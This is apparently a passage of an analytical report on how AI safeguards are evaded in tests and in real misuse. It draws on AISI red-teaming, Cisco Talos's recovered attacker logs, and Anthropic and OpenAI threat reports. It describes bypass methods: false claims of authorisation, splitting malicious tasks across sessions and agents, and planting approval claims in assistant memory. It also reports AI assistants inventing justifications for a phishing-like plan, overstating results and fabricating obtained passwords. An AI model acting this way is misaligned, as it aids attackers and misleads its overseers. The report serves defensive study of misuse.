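AISI continued to find weaknesses in its 2026 tests. In February, it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. The second result is harder to compare with AISI's own measurements because it comes from a press report.

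### OpenAI's safeguards and what they read

Developers describe their safeguards in the system cards they publish with new models. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the company applies the biology and chemistry safeguards described in the GPT-5 system card. These safeguards also work in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that a fast classifier first decides whether content is about biology. Checks that need more compute run only if it is.

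Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, whereas OpenAI's looks for a particular subject. A subject filter is easier to define, and it can send every biology question to a closer check, however innocent the wording. But its usefulness against two-phase formats depends on which text it reads. A travel filter that read only the bakery recommendation would classify the reply as being about food. If it also read Ana's message, it could recognize the subject and pass the exchange on. The explanation that Cunningham and colleagues quote specifies the subject of OpenAI's filter, but not whether the filter reads the message, the reply or both.

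The GPT-5.5 card also reports a test that covered only part of the safeguard system. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions with the biological content filters switched off and found that they withheld dangerous practical advice better than OpenAI's previous leading model. Because the filters were off, this is evidence about the model's own refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, and remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

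AISI also tested the safeguards themselves before the launch, and OpenAI opened a bounty programme in which selected researchers try to complete a series of biological safety challenges with a single jailbreak strategy. Anthropic's campaigns had a similar goal. To compare the results, readers would also need the number of attempts, the hours of work, the grading standard and the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused during the test. The refusal rate matters because a system can resist attacks while also blocking many ordinary requests. Anthropic's first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused nearly half of its normal traffic.

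## Records of real misuse

Paid testers try disguised replies because they are hired to break guarded systems. Criminals have other aims and other ways to reach them, so records of their prompts are a separate kind of evidence. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an unusually direct record in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log the user's prompts on the user's machine, and Talos collected logs from people it suspected of crime. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

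### What the attackers typed

Talos calls its collection "significant" but gives no total. Its ten case studies vary greatly in size. One covers 64 sessions, another five, and a third only two, though the assistant took more than 4,200 actions in those two. For one operator, Talos recovered instruction files and tools but no conversation. Some of the operators may have been doing legitimate work. At least one seems to have been a researcher in an authorised bug-bounty programme, and the evidence on the operator with 64 sessions is mixed.

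Talos found no sophisticated encoding. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the system under attack, which models often accepted without proof. Other users described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty. In a bulk-email operation, the assistant at first said the plan was close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of the service, the assistant dropped its objection and invented a supporting explanation. A classifier could not have determined from the full exchange whether the operator's claim was true.

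Attackers also succeeded by splitting risky tasks across sessions and files, and some opened a new session in the middle of a task. The most developed example was Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that divided a campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Its instructions used neutral verbs, much like the softened requests that got past Karne's monitors. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

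Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* names task splitting in its headline, but Talos lists it as one of several methods. Talos doesn't count how often each method was tried or failed, so the logs give no success rate for any of them.

Some attackers wrote their claims of authority into the assistant's persistent memory. One fraudster stored a statement that all targets had prior approval, and it applied to every later session. This is similar to deferred activation, except that no special phrase triggers it. Ana could do the same by writing in the family calendar that she is allowed to know everything about the trip.

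Talos concludes that safeguards achieved little when they engaged, a harsher conclusion than its cases support. Models refused to run an exploit against a live website, declined to write a form for stealing passwords, and repeatedly asked for proof of authorisation. One attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one. But in another case, the model objected to an operator's attack tool only after delivering the basic version.

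Talos says splitting works because safeguards judge each request separately. Logs from attackers' machines are weak evidence for this, since they would not normally include the provider's classifier scores or any investigation of the account.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes splitting on a larger scale. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

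The attackers had built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The program tracked the attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions. In terms of the composition argument, the attackers kept the structure *S* in their own software and sent Claude only the parts. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Talos later found the same kind of unverified claim in its logs.

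Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it does not specify the signal. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A provider can therefore detect a campaign by its volume and persistence even when the individual requests look innocent, but it could not detect Ana this way, because she needs only six questions. After the first detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

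Based on the pace and volume of activity, the company estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It adds that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the estimate doesn't measure Claude's share of the success.

Outsiders can do little to check these claims. The report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic included many indicators in its September 2026 report, but a user on X, quoted by The National (2026), still complained that the company's claims could not be verified. The complaint is partly fair, because only Anthropic has access to the conversations, though anyone can look up a domain name.

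### Harm that no single conversation contains

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, an Iranian operator split malware projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator later spread the work over smaller sessions. This agrees with the laboratory results on split tasks, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments. A weapons-engineering group in Yemen also divided its work so that no session revealed its full purpose, and Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all.

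Some misuse consists of tasks that look harmless individually, so the user doesn't have to split it up. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get around European trade controls through price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic comments that each request seemed mundane by itself.

In another case, even the complete conversations did not reveal the fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. The fraud was that the apps advertised these characters as human, and an exchange classifier does not read the advertising. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

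OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister but polished users' status reports on the same campaign (Infobae, *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Enforcement against accounts

Evidence of misuse can be spread over many conversations, so developers investigate accounts and groups of linked accounts. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic identified them through automated safeguards and human investigations.

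Some leads come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with information from WhatsApp, and Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers. Such leads don't depend on how a prompt is worded, so they can give the provider a reason to reread messages that look entirely innocent and can expose the user who sent them.

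Bans often cause only a short interruption. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform also sent its traffic through a service that stored no conversations, so investigators had less to examine. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

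A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and rotated the keys so that the activity blended in with their owners' activity. The per-user buffer that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested would have split this attacker's requests among several customers and mixed them with the customers' own requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may also use different models at different stages.

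### The closest cases to a two-phase format

None of these cases involves someone obtaining forbidden instructions through a two-phase output format. The closest cases targeted Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic withholds partly to stop competitors from training models on it. One organisation had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Others took a coded reference to the reasoning from one session and got Claude to restore the text in another. The second method has the same two steps as a two-phase format, but Anthropic had created the code, and the reasoning was valuable but not necessarily harmful.

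The same investigation found that one AI lab had tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. So some real attackers search systematically for weaknesses when the reward is high enough.

Guru and colleagues found that 64.7% of the banned accounts they studied used AI to obfuscate files or information, including by encoding them. They did this to hide malware from security software. The figure is not evidence of disguised replies, because a user can ask for this kind of help in plain language, without hiding anything from the model.

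### Why disguises are rare in the records

Attackers may not need two-phase formats. Many of those in Talos's logs got help by claiming they had permission. Others could switch models after a refusal, and the virology platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also describes a researcher working on bird flu who used only its weakest models because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work.

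Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate, as the tests on Claude Opus 4 showed, and it is awkward when the attacker wants the model to act, because a computer cannot run a command written as a riddle. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself. Disguises are more useful to someone who wants to read an explanation, such as the paid testers who used them to seek information about weapons. Talos's logs, which are about hacking and fraud, are therefore weak evidence of how a determined attacker would approach a classifier for chemistry or biology.

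The remaining possibility is that disguises work and leave no trace in the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 attackers use disguised replies. If a provider detects 2% of them and 20% of the other 800, its records will contain 4 disguised cases and 160 undisguised ones. The share of disguised cases in the records will be

4 / 164 ≈ 2.4%,

although the true share is 20%. With a perfect disguise, the recorded share would be zero.

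Talos's logs are less exposed to this bias because they came from the attackers' own mistakes, without any alarm from a provider. A disguised conversation would be in the log along with the message that set up the code. But people who leave their files open on the internet may also be careless about their prompts, and Talos still had to recognise a conversation as malicious. The number of attackers matters too. If the ten case studies were ten independent attackers drawn at random, finding no disguises among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share as high as

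1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

The full collection is probably larger, which would lower this limit, but Talos doesn't give the number needed to calculate it.

The developers' samples have further biases. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques, which favours attackers whose intentions were clear. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel it had found and were not typical of misuse. Neither sample is suitable for estimating how common a method is among all attackers.

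Commercial interests may also affect what companies publish. WDBO noted that Anthropic released its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and Cisco sells security products. Admissions of failure are more credible because they are embarrassing. Anthropic acknowledges that one user linked to Chinese security services got a surveillance report from Claude by asking again after a refusal. It also acknowledges that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

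A search that selects conversations by something other than suspicious text would give better evidence about hidden disguises. Anthropic ran one such search on biology, covering 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Selecting by institution could bring a disguised conversation into the sample, but reviewers would still have to notice the disguise.
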